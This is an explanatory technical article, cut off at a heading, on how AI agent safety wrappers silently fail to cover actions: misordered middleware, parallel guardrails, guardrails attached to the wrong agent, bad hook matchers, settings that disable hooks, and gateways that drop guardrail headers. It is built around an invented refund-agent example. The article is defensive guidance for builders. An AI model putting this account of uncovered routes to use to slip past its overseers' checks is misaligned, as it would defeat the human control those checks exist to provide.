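# Silent misconfiguration of safety wrappers in AI agent code

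## What safety wrappers are, and how one can be off without anyone noticing

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output, such as editing a file, searching a database or refunding a customer. The model sometimes specifies the wrong action, so developers put code around it to check, change, log or block its inputs and outputs. Any such code, or a setting that does the same job, is a safety wrapper. Examples include filters on user messages, approval prompts, lists of forbidden commands and sandboxes.

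A safety wrapper is silently misconfigured when it appears in the code and the design document, but some or all of the agent's actions never pass through it, without causing a crash or an alert. This is harder to notice than a missing wrapper, whose absence a careful reader of the code can see. Understanding this problem requires a fairly exact picture of how an agent acts and where a check can stop it.

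### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, passes it text, runs the functions it requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's article about its coding agent, describes the harness as "the core agent loop and execution logic". A tool call is the model's structured request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. Because the harness runs the function, a check meant to stop an action has to act between the model's request and the effect.

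*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for a toolkit built on its Claude models, describes a loop that starts when the harness sends the model the user's prompt, standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model answers with text, tool calls or both. The harness then runs each requested tool, and it is at this step that actions take effect, such as changing a file or moving money. The harness returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without any tool calls. That last answer goes to the user.

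Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix failing tests. The model first requests a run of the test suite, which shows three failures. It then requests to read two files, edit one of them and run the tests again, and finally reports success in plain text. One sentence from the user led to two shell commands and a changed file without control returning to the developer's code in between, so any checking had to happen inside the loop or underneath it.

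OpenAI's *Running agents* describes nearly the same cycle but adds a handoff, in which the model passes the task to another agent with its own instructions and tools. The harness then continues with that agent. A single run can therefore involve several agents, so it matters where a builder attaches a check.

### Where each kind of wrapper sits

A guardrail is a wrapper that inspects an input, an output or a tool call and can stop the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that an input guardrail receives the same message as the agent and returns a verdict. If the verdict is bad, the harness throws an error and halts. The guardrail is often a second, cheaper model that answers one narrow question. An output guardrail checks the agent's final answer in the same way. Tool guardrails wrap a particular function and run before and after it. They can let the call through, skip it and send the model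 a message instead, or stop the whole run.

A hook is a script or function that the user supplies and the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. A matcher, which is a pattern compared with the name of the event or tool, determines when the hook applies. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example of a hook that blocks destructive deletions. Its matcher selects calls to the shell tool, and a further condition selects commands that delete files. The harness starts the script only when both match, and the script refuses the call if it finds a forced, recursive deletion.

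Permission rules are simpler because they are entries in a settings file rather than programs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an allow rule lets a tool run without manual approval, an ask rule prompts the user, and a deny rule forbids the tool. The harness checks deny rules before ask rules. Human approval puts a person at the same point in the loop. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a version in which the harness records an interruption instead of running the tool, then returns the paused state of the run. The developer's application approves or rejects the pending call, and the same run resumes where it stopped.

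The remaining two kinds sit outside the harness. A gateway sits on the network between the harness and its tool servers. Many of these servers are separate programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For instance, the rules described in agentgateway's *MCP authorization* control which tools, prompts and resources a client can reach. According to Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, the gateway's policies apply to traffic that passes through its endpoint, so they don't cover traffic that takes another route.

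A sandbox works at a still lower level. The operating system blocks certain file and network operations for whatever runs inside it, without inspecting tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and every process they start, while permission rules govern the built-in tools for reading and editing files. The University of Vermont gives its Claude Code users a table of which control covers what, which suggests that the division isn't obvious to new users.

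All of these have an enforcement point, the place in the system where a wrapper inspects an action and can stop it. In *guardscope*, a framework for measuring such controls, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) note that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross its enforcement point. They count an action as checked if its route crosses an enforcement point, prevented if something outside the policy blocks it (such as a filter on outgoing network traffic), and bypassed if neither happens. Coverage is the share of an agent's actions, or of its kinds of action, that cross an enforcement point. Toyoda and colleagues count 15 routes by which an agent can act, so coverage is seldom complete.

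### A refund system

A small invented example makes the rest easier to follow. An online shop runs a support system with two agents. The triage agent reads each customer's message and works out what it is about; if it is about money, the triage agent hands off to a refunds agent. (This is a stock arrangement. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, picked out a sample of almost exactly this shape when OpenAI released its agent library.) The refunds agent has three things to work with:

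- `issue_refund`, a function in the shop's own code;
- a hosted file search, which runs on the model provider's servers and looks things up in the shop's policy documents;
- a payments MCP server, which offers tools for looking up charges and sending money back.

The shop has put three wrappers around these. An abuse check, which is a type of input guardrail, screens what the user writes. A person has to approve any refund above $100. A redactor removes card numbers before the harness writes anything to the log.

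When everything works, a customer's message asking for a $250 refund passes the abuse check and reaches the triage agent, which hands it off to the refunds agent. The refunds agent searches the policy files, finds that the order qualifies, and asks to call `issue_refund` with an amount of 250. The harness pauses the run until someone in the support office reviews and approves the request. The function then issues the refund, the redactor strips the card number from the record, and the customer gets a confirmation. The shop's managers believe every such request is handled this way.

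### What counts as silent misconfiguration

A silent misconfiguration occurs when a safety wrapper is present and its owners believe it is active, but it does not check or cannot stop some of the agent's actions, and no error halts the work. An example is the shop sending out $250 refunds without the pause, even though the approval step is still in the code.

Silent misconfiguration differs from a working check that decides wrongly. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent claim, or an abuse check lets a threat pass, the remedy is better judgment, through more time for the reviewer or a better classifier. With misconfiguration, the check either didn't run on the action or ran too late to stop it. A check that runs in time can still decide wrongly. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a paper on turning policies into runtime checks, cites earlier work for the point that even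 proof that a guardrail ran does not prove safety.

This failure also doesn't require an attacker. A builder creates the gap by mistake, and although an attacker may exploit it, an honest customer's ordinary request for $250 will bypass the disconnected approval step too.

A control that somebody switched off on purpose is not a silent misconfiguration, because its owners know it is off. For example, Claude Code has a mode that approves nearly every action without asking, and a developer who selects it knows what they are getting. But a deliberate setting does count as a misconfiguration when it disables a check the developer meant to keep. A developer who writes an allow rule to reduce prompts may not realize that the rule also skips the approval function they wrote for the same tool. Anthropic warns in its documentation that checks in that function are then "silently bypassed".

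A "silent" fault can still leave a trace. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant agent in daily use, describes a component that could not find its registry file and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. The component logged the fallback, but nobody read the entry.

### Why nothing gives it away

A working check either blocks an action or lets it through, and because most actions are harmless, it nearly always lets them through. A check that never runs also lets them through, so on an ordinary day the two produce the same refunds and replies, and neither raises an alert.

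Anthropic's deletion hook can look much the same whether it is working or off. If the script runs and finds nothing to block, it exits without output and the call continues through the normal permission steps. The call continues the same way if a mistake in the matcher keeps the script from starting.

How long a disabled check can pass for a working one depends on how often it should fire. Suppose a working check would block one action in a thousand, each independent of the others. The chance that it blocks nothing in 500 actions is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61%, so seeing no blocks after 500 actions is almost no evidence of trouble. That chance falls to the usual 5% significance level only after about 3,000 actions, and even then someone has to be counting to notice. In the shop, staff who approve ten refunds a day would notice by the afternoon if the requests stopped, but the abuse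 check might fire only twice a year, so it could be off for a very long time before anyone noticed.

Something similar happened in the system that Wu studied. Its owner had written hundreds of automatic checks on the system's condition. The program that ran them read each check's code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 of the checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months the program ran empty code for those 67 checks, and they all passed because empty code reports no errors. The owner discovered the fault only after deliberately introducing a violation to test a new check, which passed anyway. Wu concludes that a check that hasn't been validated can't be distinguished from one that checks nothing.

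The mechanism clearly carries over to other people's agents, but the numbers will not, because these were audits rather than gates in front of tool calls, in one system with one human operator. Wu also found that people caught about 70% of the study's silent failures, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, by reading what the system sent them and noticing that it looked wrong. That figure may be too high for safety wrappers, because nothing looks wrong when an approval step is missing and the customer gets the refund with a well-written confirmation.

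Better records help somewhat. Tracing in OpenAI's toolkit, which is on by default in the usual server setup, can record guardrails as well as tool calls and handoffs, according to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*. In principle, this makes it possible to tell a check that ran and found nothing from one that did not run. But a disconnected check leaves no line in the trace, and people rarely look for missing lines.

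### Two principles from 1975

The problem is much older than agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) observed that mistakes that allow unwanted access go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use does not usually include attempts to gain that access. Two of the eight design principles they listed apply directly to safety wrappers.

Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority," which in the terms above means coverage of 100%. Saltzer and Schroeder meant it to apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. In the shop, two of the refunds agent's tools can send money to a customer, `issue_refund` and the payments server, so complete mediation requires the $100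 rule to hold for both.

Fail-safe defaults, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, means that the system refuses access unless some rule grants it. The argument for it is really an argument about which mistakes people notice. If the shop keeps a list of permitted tools and someone forgets an entry, the agent can't do its job and a colleague complains the same day. If the shop keeps a list of forbidden tools and someone forgets an entry, the agent works beautifully. Both kinds of list turn up in a single harness. In its default mode Claude Code's toolkit refuses any call that needs approval unless something approves it, whereas a hook blocks only what its author thought to match. (What a system does when the check itself crashes is a related question, but a separate one.)

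Builders have adopted the two principles less than their age would suggest. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege, another of the eight, had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Agents have probably not made complete mediation easier, because even one refunds agent mixes a local function, a hosted tool and an outside server, and each has its own place for a check.

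A safety wrapper can be silently misconfigured in four ways. The order can be wrong, so that the check runs after the action has taken effect, or an earlier rule determines the outcome before the check runs. The scope can be wrong, so that the check is attached to one agent, tool or settings file while the action goes through another. A code path can be uncovered, so that the model's output leads to a real effect without passing through an enforcement point. Finally, the check can fail open, which means the harness lets the action proceed when the check crashes, times out or never loads.

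## Order: checks that run too late or are overruled

Most harnesses let a developer nest several wrappers around one tool. With three wrappers, the harness in effect calls `w1(w2(w3(tool)))`. The request passes from the outermost wrapper, `w1`, to the innermost, `w3`, and the result passes back through them in reverse order. The agent framework LangChain documents this pattern for its wrappers, which it calls middleware. Hooks that run before the model run in the order the developer lists them, hooks that run after it run in reverse order, and where hooks wrap a call, the first in the list surrounds all the others.

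Two wrappers commute if swapping them never changes the result or the side effects, as with two wrappers that only count calls. A pair usually fails to commute when one wrapper changes something the other reads or can stop a call before it reaches the other, and most safety wrappers do at least one of these. Five wrappers have 5! = 120 possible orders. If the redactor has to come before the logger, only 60 of those are right, and if two of the other three wrappers also need a fixed order, only 30 are. An agent that uses one of the other 90 orders will usually start up and handle ordinary requests without an error.

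Web developers have dealt with this problem for years, and some agent software copies their designs. Cappylab's *Middleware chain*, the documentation of a small project for MCP servers, describes a dispatcher in the style of Koa, a JavaScript web framework. In ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, a request passes through middleware in the order in which the program adds it. The component that serves static files answers requests itself and doesn't check authorization. If a program adds it before the authorization step, anyone can request those files, even though the authorization step still protects the other pages. This is fine for public files such as logos, but it exposes private ones such as invoices.

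### A logger outside the redactor

Suppose the refund shop uses one wrapper to log requests and another to redact card numbers. If the logger is outermost, it records each request before the redactor runs, so card numbers end up in the log. Refunds still go out as usual, and a developer who tests the redactor alone will find nothing wrong, because it works correctly on the text it receives.

There is a good reason to put the logger outermost, as Cappylab does with its telemetry: the log then includes calls that a later check refuses. If the check ran first, refused calls would not be logged, and the developers would not see that an agent keeps sending bad requests.

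Swapping the two wrappers doesn't fully fix the problem. An inner logger gets the cleaned request, but it also gets the tool's result before the redactor does, so a card number in a payment record ends up in the log. If card numbers can appear in both requests and results, neither order keeps them all out of the log. The shop has to redact in two places or make redaction part of the step that writes to the log.

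Pydantic AI, a Python agent framework, has a related fault that appears only when another check blocks the user's message. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes a chain of checks on that message, each of which can allow the text, block it or replace it. A replacement passes to the next check, but it reaches the message history only if the whole chain finishes.

Suppose the shop runs the redactor and then the abuse check. When a polite customer includes a card number, the history ends up without it. If the customer is abusive, the abuse check blocks the redacted text, but the original message stays in the history with the card number in it. Pydantic AI treats any history that the application passes into a later run as trusted, so the card number could reach the model with the customer's next message.

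Pydantic advises putting the redactor last when this matters. But a block ends the chain wherever it happens, so a blocked abusive message would never reach a redactor at the end, and the original would presumably still stay in the history. Cleaning the history before storing or reusing it looks safer.

### An approval for a different amount

Suppose the shop later adds a wrapper that raises partial refunds for faulty goods to the full price of the order. A customer reports one broken item in a $250 order, and the refunds agent calls `issue_refund` with an amount of 50.

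If the approval wrapper is on the outside, it reads 50, which is under the $100 limit, and passes the call on. The faulty-goods wrapper then changes the amount to 250, and the function pays $250 without approval. If the faulty-goods wrapper is on the outside instead, the approval wrapper reads 250 and pauses the run. Human review alone doesn't fix the wrong order. If the limit were $20, a member of staff would approve a request for $50, and the shop would still pay $250.

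A check on a tool's arguments should therefore run after everything that can change them, which usually means as close to the tool as possible. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. Pydantic AI places tool guards innermost by default, so they run after other components have modified the arguments. Tool guards that share this position run in list order, so two of them can still be in the wrong order. When a tool guard replaces the arguments, the message history keeps the model's original ones. If the shop wrote its faulty-goods rule as a tool guard, the transcript would still show $50 when the bank statement showed $250.

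Sometimes the type of hook determines when it runs, and rearranging the list won't change the order. According to Mintlify's copy of the LangChain documentation, after-model hooks run before hooks that wrap a tool call. An approval check written as an after-model hook will therefore always run before a rewrite in a tool wrapper.

Anthropic states that Claude Code applies its permission rules after a hook rewrites the arguments, so a deny rule still catches a command that a hook made dangerous. But hooks on the same event run in parallel, so a hook that checks an amount may not receive another hook's correction to it.

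Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a classifier reviews calls in place of the user. The classifier reviews the arguments the model wrote, and if a hook then changes them, the harness can deny the call. The model may submit the changed version for a new review. If it repeats that version exactly, the harness ignores any further changes by the hook, so the call runs as the classifier reviewed it. (Some hooks in settings files can still change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial.) The shop could similarly store the exact arguments with each approval and refuse to pay if they have changed.

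### Checks that run beside the agent

By default, an input guardrail in OpenAI's Agents SDK starts at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but OpenAI warns in its documentation that the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers.

In the shop, the handoff from the triage agent to the refunds agent gives the abuse check a little extra time. If the shop merges the two agents to speed up replies, the first tool call can now be a small refund that needs no approval. The diagram shows what happens to an honest message under three arrangements, using invented timings of 900 ms for the abuse check and 600 ms for the model to request the refund.

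```
                0     300   600   900   1200  1500 ms
Parallel
  check         ==================| verdict
  model         ============| refund starts
Blocking
  check         ==================| verdict
  model                           ============| refund starts
Parallel, but tools wait
  check         ==================| verdict
  model         ============......| refund starts
```

If the message is abusive, the parallel arrangement starts the refund 300 ms before the guardrail returns its verdict. The SDk then halts the run, and the record shows that the guardrail triggered, so it looks as if the guardrail worked. The refund never starts under the other two arrangements.

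A developer selects blocking mode by setting `runInParallel` to false, or `run_in_parallel` in the Python version. Every honest customer then waits an extra 900 ms. But an input guardrail runs only once, on the initial message, so the delay doesn't recur with each tool call. Few customers would notice it in a run that lasts half a minute. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, which is surely true of an agent that can send money.

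With Pydantic AI's parallel input guards, the model starts at once, but no tool runs until the guard has finished. The first tool call therefore starts once the model has requested it and the guard has passed the message, here at 900 ms. An honest customer waits 300 ms longer than with OpenAI's default, while a blocked message wastes some tokens but triggers no tool calls. A parallel guard in Pydantic AI can't rewrite the message, because the model already has the original, so a redactor has to run before the model starts.

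The parallel default is hard to catch in testing because the code doesn't fix the order. If the abuse check usually takes 400 ms, it finishes before the first refund on most days and is late only when the guardrail's model is slow. A developer who tests with a fast stand-in for that model will see the check block the refund every time.

OpenAI has narrowed the gap with two fixes to the Python version of its SDK. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*, a copy of the release notes, lists one that cancels the model's task when a parallel input guardrail triggers. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists one that stops tools from running in streamed runs once the SDK knows that a guardrail has triggered. Both fixes take effect only after the guardrail triggers, so neither would have stopped the refund at 600 ms.

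OpenAI's sample code for input guardrails explicitly sets blocking mode, but a developer who writes the same guardrail from memory may leave the setting out. In *Why Agents SDK needs a before tool call hook*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer sketches a budget check as an input guardrail without the setting, so by default it would run alongside the agent whose spending it should limit. A sounder suggestion in the thread is to check the budget in the code of each expensive tool and keep a hard limit outside the agent loop.

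### Text that reaches the user before the check ends

Output checks have a similar problem when the harness streams the answer, sending it to the user piece by piece as the model produces it. An output guardrail normally needs the whole answer. If an answer takes four seconds to generate and a card number appears in the first half second, the number is on the customer's screen for about three and a half seconds before the check begins. According to Pydantic's documentation, neither blocking nor replacing the answer can take back text already sent.

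OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the same tradeoff between speed and safety in a separate library of ready-made guardrails. By default, this library finishes every check before it shows any output. In streaming mode, it shows text while the output checks are still running, so forbidden content may briefly appear. The Agents SDK has the opposite default and starts the agent before the checks finish, so a developer used to one could easily assume the wrong default in the other.

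In some products, the check can't stop the text from reaching the user. The gateway Portkey forwards a streamed answer as it arrives and sends the guardrail's result in an additional chunk at the end. The developer's program then has to handle text that the user may already have read. Unless the developer turns off strict compatibility with OpenAI's format, the guardrail still runs, but the gateway never sends its result.

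The usual remedy is to hold some text back until it has been checked. *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, a proposal for the AI module of the web publishing system Drupal, would use start and stop patterns to decide which text to hold. Pydantic AI has a stream guard that holds each complete part of the response, such as a block of text, until it passes the check. The user sees none of that part until the model has finished it, which removes much of the benefit of streaming. The guard also covers only one way of reading the stream, and another, `run_stream()`, can expose the beginning of a part before the guard decides.

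Claude Code has a hook that receives newly completed lines in batches and can replace them before they appear on screen. Anthropic suggests using it to hide API keys and internal hostnames. However, the hook could miss a secret that is split across two batches. It also changes only what appears on screen, so the saved transcript and the text sent back to the model still contain the original.

### Hooks that answer after the action

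A check can also run too late because a developer attached it to the wrong event. In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook can block a tool call, while a `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool has succeeded. If the later hook signals a refusal, the harness passes its message to the model, but the tool may already have deleted a file or sent money. The event names differ by only a few letters in the settings file, and either hook will run, detect the same violation and report it.

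Pydantic AI's checks on tool results have the same limit. Such a check can hide a result from the model or prompt the model to retry. A retry runs the tool again, so in the shop, a check that rejected a refund receipt because of its wording could cause a second refund.

A hook on the right event can still return its decision too late. Some developers move slow work into a background process so that the hook finishes quickly. Claude Code stops reading a hook's output shortly after the hook's own process exits, so if the background process then prints a denial, the denial has no effect and the tool runs. Claude Code also has an `async` setting that runs the whole hook in the background, which works for uploading metrics but not for policy checks, because the tool runs without waiting for the result.

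The order of lines inside the script matters too. Anthropic gives an example of a hook that runs a policy check and then uploads metrics. A script normally exits with the code of its last line, so without an explicit instruction to stop when the check refuses, a successful upload would replace the refusal with a code that means success. Anthropic's version includes that instruction, and a developer who tidied it away would see no change until the first call that the policy forbids. (Hooks that crash or time out are a different matter, which belongs with failing open.)

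### Which verdict wins

When several checks apply to the same call, the harness needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Claude Code takes the strictest verdict from its `PreToolUse` hooks, ranking them from strictest to most lenient as deny, defer, ask the user, and allow. The order of the hooks therefore doesn't affect the verdict, and one hook's approval can't cancel another's denial. Deny and ask rules in the settings also apply whatever a hook returns. Taking the strictest verdict is probably the best protection against order mistakes, although it doesn't help with wrappers that rewrite arguments.

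TanStack, which makes a JavaScript toolkit for AI applications, describes the opposite rule for checks that run before a tool. The harness uses the first decision that any piece of middleware returns and skips the rest for that call. Rewriting the arguments and answering from a cache both count as decisions. In the shop, if a wrapper raised the amount from $50 to $250, the harness would therefore skip any approval check placed after it. The check would still run on calls that the wrapper left alone, so it would seem to work most of the time.

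The rules for combining middleware can also differ between hooks in one framework. *Composition Rules*, from the documentation of the small framework CubePi, says that before a tool runs, the first block stops the call, but after the tool runs, later middleware overrides earlier middleware. A redactor early in the list can clean a tool's result, only for a later wrapper to overwrite it. At the step that converts messages for the model, only the last middleware runs. If a developer put a redactor there and later added a formatter after it, the redactor would no longer run.

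Claude Code has exceptions to its strict ranking. Besides the hooks that run before every tool call, it has hooks that run when a call needs permission. These can run alongside the application's own approval function, and the first decision applies. If the shop had a quick script that approved routine requests and a slower function that asked a member of staff, the script's decision would apply whenever it made one.

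A deferral ends the turn so that an application can collect an answer and resume later. Claude Code applies it only in non-interactive runs, and only when the model makes a single tool call in the turn. If the model makes several calls at once, the harness logs a warning, ignores the deferral and sends the call through the normal permission steps. A shop that deferred each refund to its staff could miss this problem if it tested only one refund at a time. If a customer then asked for two refunds in one message and the model requested both together, the harness would ignore both deferrals, and an allow rule for the refund tool would let both payments through.

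## Scope: checks attached to the wrong agent, tool or settings file

A check can run at the right moment and make the final decision, yet still cover fewer actions than its developer thinks. Its coverage depends on the agent it belongs to, the tool name in its matcher, the event, the settings file, and the kind of session that reads that file. A mistake in any of these usually leaves a valid configuration, which the harness loads without an error. The check still works well on the actions it does cover, and those may be the only ones the developer tests.

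### First agents and last agents

According to OpenAI, the Agents SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. A tool guardrail runs on every call to its function, whichever agent makes the call.

Suppose the shop's developer attaches the abuse check, an input guardrail, to the refunds agent because that agent can send money. A customer's message goes to the triage agent first. The refunds agent takes over after the run has started, so the check never runs. If the developer tests the refunds agent alone, it is both the first and last agent in the run, so every guardrail on it works.

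Now suppose the abuse check is correctly placed on the triage agent, and the shop adds an output guardrail there to block answers that contain a card number. The guardrail checks only the replies that the triage agent writes itself, such as those about opening hours. When the triage agent hands off a refund, the refunds agent writes the reply, which is the one likely to contain a card number, and no guardrail checks it.

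A later change can also break a correct setup. To save a step, the shop might send a customer's second message straight to the refunds agent. That agent is then the first in its run, so the abuse check on the triage agent doesn't run, and the message goes unchecked even if the customer has become abusive after a refusal.

| Check | Triage agent answers alone | Triage agent hands off | Follow-up starts with refunds agent |
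|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail on triage agent | Runs | Runs | Doesn't run |
| Input guardrail on refunds agent | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Runs |
| Output guardrail on triage agent | Runs | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Output guardrail on refunds agent | Doesn't run | Runs | Runs |
| Tool guardrail on `issue_refund` | No call to check | Runs | Runs |
| Approval on `issue_refund` | No call to check | Runs | Runs |

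Attaching both guardrails to both agents fills the gaps in the first four rows. The input guardrail still checks only what the customer wrote, not what the triage agent passed on or what the file search returned. The approval step is more robust because OpenAI's harness pauses for it after a handoff and when one agent calls another as a tool.

OpenAI's design is reasonable, since an input guardrail is meant to screen the user's message, and repeating it at each handoff would add delay and expense. But the developer writes the guardrail into a particular agent's definition, which makes it look as if it protects that agent.

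In Claude Code, by contrast, hooks from settings files and plugins also run inside subagents. Claude Code passes each hook the subagent's name and identifier so that a script can tell which agent made the call. A developer can also define a hook in a subagent's own file, but that hook runs only while the subagent is working, so it doesn't apply if the main agent does the same task itself.

Hooks can also come with a skill, which is a set of instructions that the user or the model can invoke for a task. Anthropic's example is a skill named `secure-operations` that runs a security check before each shell command. The harness registers the hook when the skill is invoked and keeps it for the rest of the session, so earlier commands go unchecked. A skill's hook can also carry the setting `once: true`, which removes it after its first successful run. A run that finds nothing wrong counts as successful,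 so a security check with this setting would be removed after the first harmless command, leaving all later commands unchecked.

### Names that match no tool

Claude Code treats a matcher as an exact name or a list of exact names if it contains only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, spaces, commas and vertical bars. If it contains any other character, Claude Code treats it as a regular expression, a search pattern that can match anywhere in the tool's name.

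Tools from an MCP server have names of the form `mcp__<server>__<tool>`. A developer who wants to cover every tool from a server called `memory` might write `mcp__memory`. This matcher contains only exact-match characters, so the harness looks for a tool with exactly that name and finds none. The correct matcher is `mcp__memory__.*`, where `.*` means "anything". In the shop, a hook with the matcher `mcp__payments` would never run, although someone reading the settings file would think it checked the payments server.

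Even the correct pattern can stop working if the server is moved into a plugin, because the harness then adds the plugin's name to the tool names. If the shop packaged its payments server in a plugin called `shop`, tool names that began with `mcp__payments__` would instead begin with `mcp__plugin_shop_payments__`. The old matcher would no longer match them, even though the hook hadn't changed and the tools still worked as before.

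The exact-match rule also affects built-in tools. The matcher `Edit|Write` leaves out `NotebookEdit`, which changes notebook files. `Edit.*` covers both `Edit` and `NotebookEdit` because it is a regular expression.

A pattern matches tools only by name, so it can miss a tool that does the same thing under a different name. Anthropic's documentation gives `mcp__.*__write.*` for validating write operations from any MCP server, but this matches only tools whose names start with `write`. It misses the memory server's `create_entities` tool, which appears in the same documentation and presumably also writes. In the shop, a hook on tools whose names start with `refund` would not run for a payments tool called `reverse_charge`.

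An `if` condition narrows a hook further, but it holds only one rule for one tool. The Windows version of Anthropic's deletion hook therefore has two entries, one for Bash and one for PowerShell. If a developer added PowerShell to the matcher and kept the single Bash condition, the harness would skip the script for every PowerShell command. Folder patterns are also easy to misread. `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder in the working directory, while a project with several packages may have a `src` folder in each.

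A hook's `if` condition and its matcher have opposite effects when a developer puts them on the wrong event. The harness evaluates `if` only on tool events, and a hook with an `if` condition never runs on any other event, such as the submission of a prompt. A matcher on an event that doesn't support matchers has no effect, so the hook runs every time. The second mistake is much easier to find, because a hook that runs too often will eventually block or delay something it shouldn't.

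Anthropic calls the `if` filter best-effort and recommends permission rules for any restriction that must be enforced. Claude Code's `/hooks` menu lists each configured hook and the file or plugin it came from. The menu can reveal that a hook didn't load, but it is less useful for finding a bad matcher, because a hook that matches no tool should still appear.

### Which settings files a session reads

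Claude Code can take hooks from a user's personal settings file, a project file that the team commits to its repository, a local project file that usually stays on one machine, and an administrator's managed settings. It combines the hooks and permission rules from all four sources. Most other settings follow an order of precedence, which Anthropic gives as managed settings first, then the command line, then local, project and user settings.

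That difference matters for `disableAllHooks`, which is an ordinary setting. A developer can't switch off one hook and keep its entry in the file, so someone debugging one hook may well switch off all of them. If they then commit the setting to the project file, it overrides their colleagues' user settings and stops every hook in that project, including personal ones, except the administrator's.

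Administrators can cause a similar loss while trying to tighten security. The managed setting `allowManagedHooksOnly` blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins. It keeps out untrusted scripts, but it also disables any protective hook a team wrote for itself.

Which hooks apply also depends on where the agent runs. A cloud session works on a fresh copy of the repository on one of Anthropic's virtual machines. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* states that hooks in the committed project settings file apply there, but the user's own configuration doesn't. If a developer has a personal hook that blocks force-pushes on a laptop, that hook won't run when the same task moves to the cloud.

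Hooks in the committed file don't run everywhere either. Claude Tag, which lets people assign tasks to Claude from Slack, uses the same cloud infrastructure. It loads a repository's instructions and skills, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't run the hooks in the project's settings file. The agent may therefore read the team's rule about force-pushes without a hook to enforce it.

An organization's policy can also fail to reach some sessions. If an administrator installs it as a file on each laptop, cloud sessions don't apply it. If the administrator enters it in Anthropic's web console, cloud sessions fetch it, but it doesn't reach sessions that sign in through a Claude apps gateway, which is a service the organization runs between its developers and a model provider. For those sessions, the administrator has to put the policy in the gateway's own configuration.

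Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, runs Claude Code sessions inside its tabs and passes them a list of permitted network destinations. On a machine where an administrator has installed managed settings, Claude Code ignores settings from the program that launched it, including this list, unless the managed settings include an opt-in. Anthropic says that without the opt-in, these sessions run without the network restriction "and nothing warns you". An organization can therefore lose this protection by installing its own policy file.

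Whether hooks run also depends on whether the folder is trusted. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder interactively, Claude Code holds back hooks from every settings file, including the user's own, until the user accepts a dialog. A non-interactive run has no dialog, so Claude Code treats the folder as trusted and runs the project's hooks. Hooks defined in a project subagent's file are an exception, because they run only if a person has already accepted the dialog for that folder. A nightly job on a new machine, where nobody has accepted the dialog, would therefore run the project's general hooks but not its subagent's hooks.

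Since version 2.1.304, the skills from any one source, such as a project or a plugin, can register at most 1,024 hooks in a session, and the matchers for those hooks can total at most 16,384 characters. A skill that would exceed either limit runs without any of its hooks. The totals build up as the session invokes skills, so the same skill can have its hooks in one session and lack them in another where it is invoked later. Few teams will have that many hooks, but a team that does would have to search the debug log to find out why a check is missing.

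### A guardrail header that the gateway drops

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, offers guardrails that filter the text going to and from a model. A company that connects Claude Code directly to Bedrock names its guardrail in headers, which are labeled lines sent with each request, and Anthropic tells it to put those headers in the settings file. If the company later places a Claude apps gateway in between, the gateway doesn't forward the guardrail header, so the administrator has to name the guardrail in the gateway's configuration. If nobody does, Bedrock still answers every request but doesn't filter the text, even though the settings file still names a guardrail.

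Anthropic (2026) added a warning about this on November 6, 2026. When the gateway starts, it writes a line to its log if managed settings name a Bedrock guardrail in a header but no Bedrock connection in the gateway's configuration has a guardrail. As in Wu's study, the warning helps only if someone reads the log. It also checks managed settings, so it probably won't catch a header in a developer's own file.

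Other gateways can create the same problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a gateway for agents that forwards only the headers on a list its owner supplies. This is a sensible precaution, but adding such a gateway can disable any check that depends on a header not on the list.

Not Diamond's *Internal Gateway* describes a proxy that runs on the developer's machine between Claude Code and the provider. If managed settings give Claude Code a different address, requests bypass the proxy. The proxy checks for this conflict at launch and does not start if it finds one. This interrupts work until someone corrects the setting, but the mistake is far more likely to get fixed than if the proxy only logged it.

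According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway configuration*, the gateway refuses to start if some Bedrock connections have a guardrail and others don't, because it could otherwise switch from a filtered connection to an unfiltered one during an outage. The rule doesn't cover most other providers. If a company lists the Anthropic API as a backup, requests sent there when Bedrock is overloaded don't go through the guardrail.

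The guardrail may also check less of each request than its owner expects. Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, needs special tags around the text it should check, and the gateway adds none by default. A setting that Anthropic introduced on October 31, 2026 adds them, but once a request contains any tags, every filter in the guardrail skips the untagged parts, so turning on one filter can reduce what the others check. In Anthropic's testing, a word filter didn't check tool results with or without tags, which is a serious gap for an agent that reads files and web pages. By default, a request guard in agentgateway also checks only the system prompt and ordinary messages. A developer has to set a `scope` field before a Bedrock guardrail checks the content of tool calls.

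### When an upgrade changes the range

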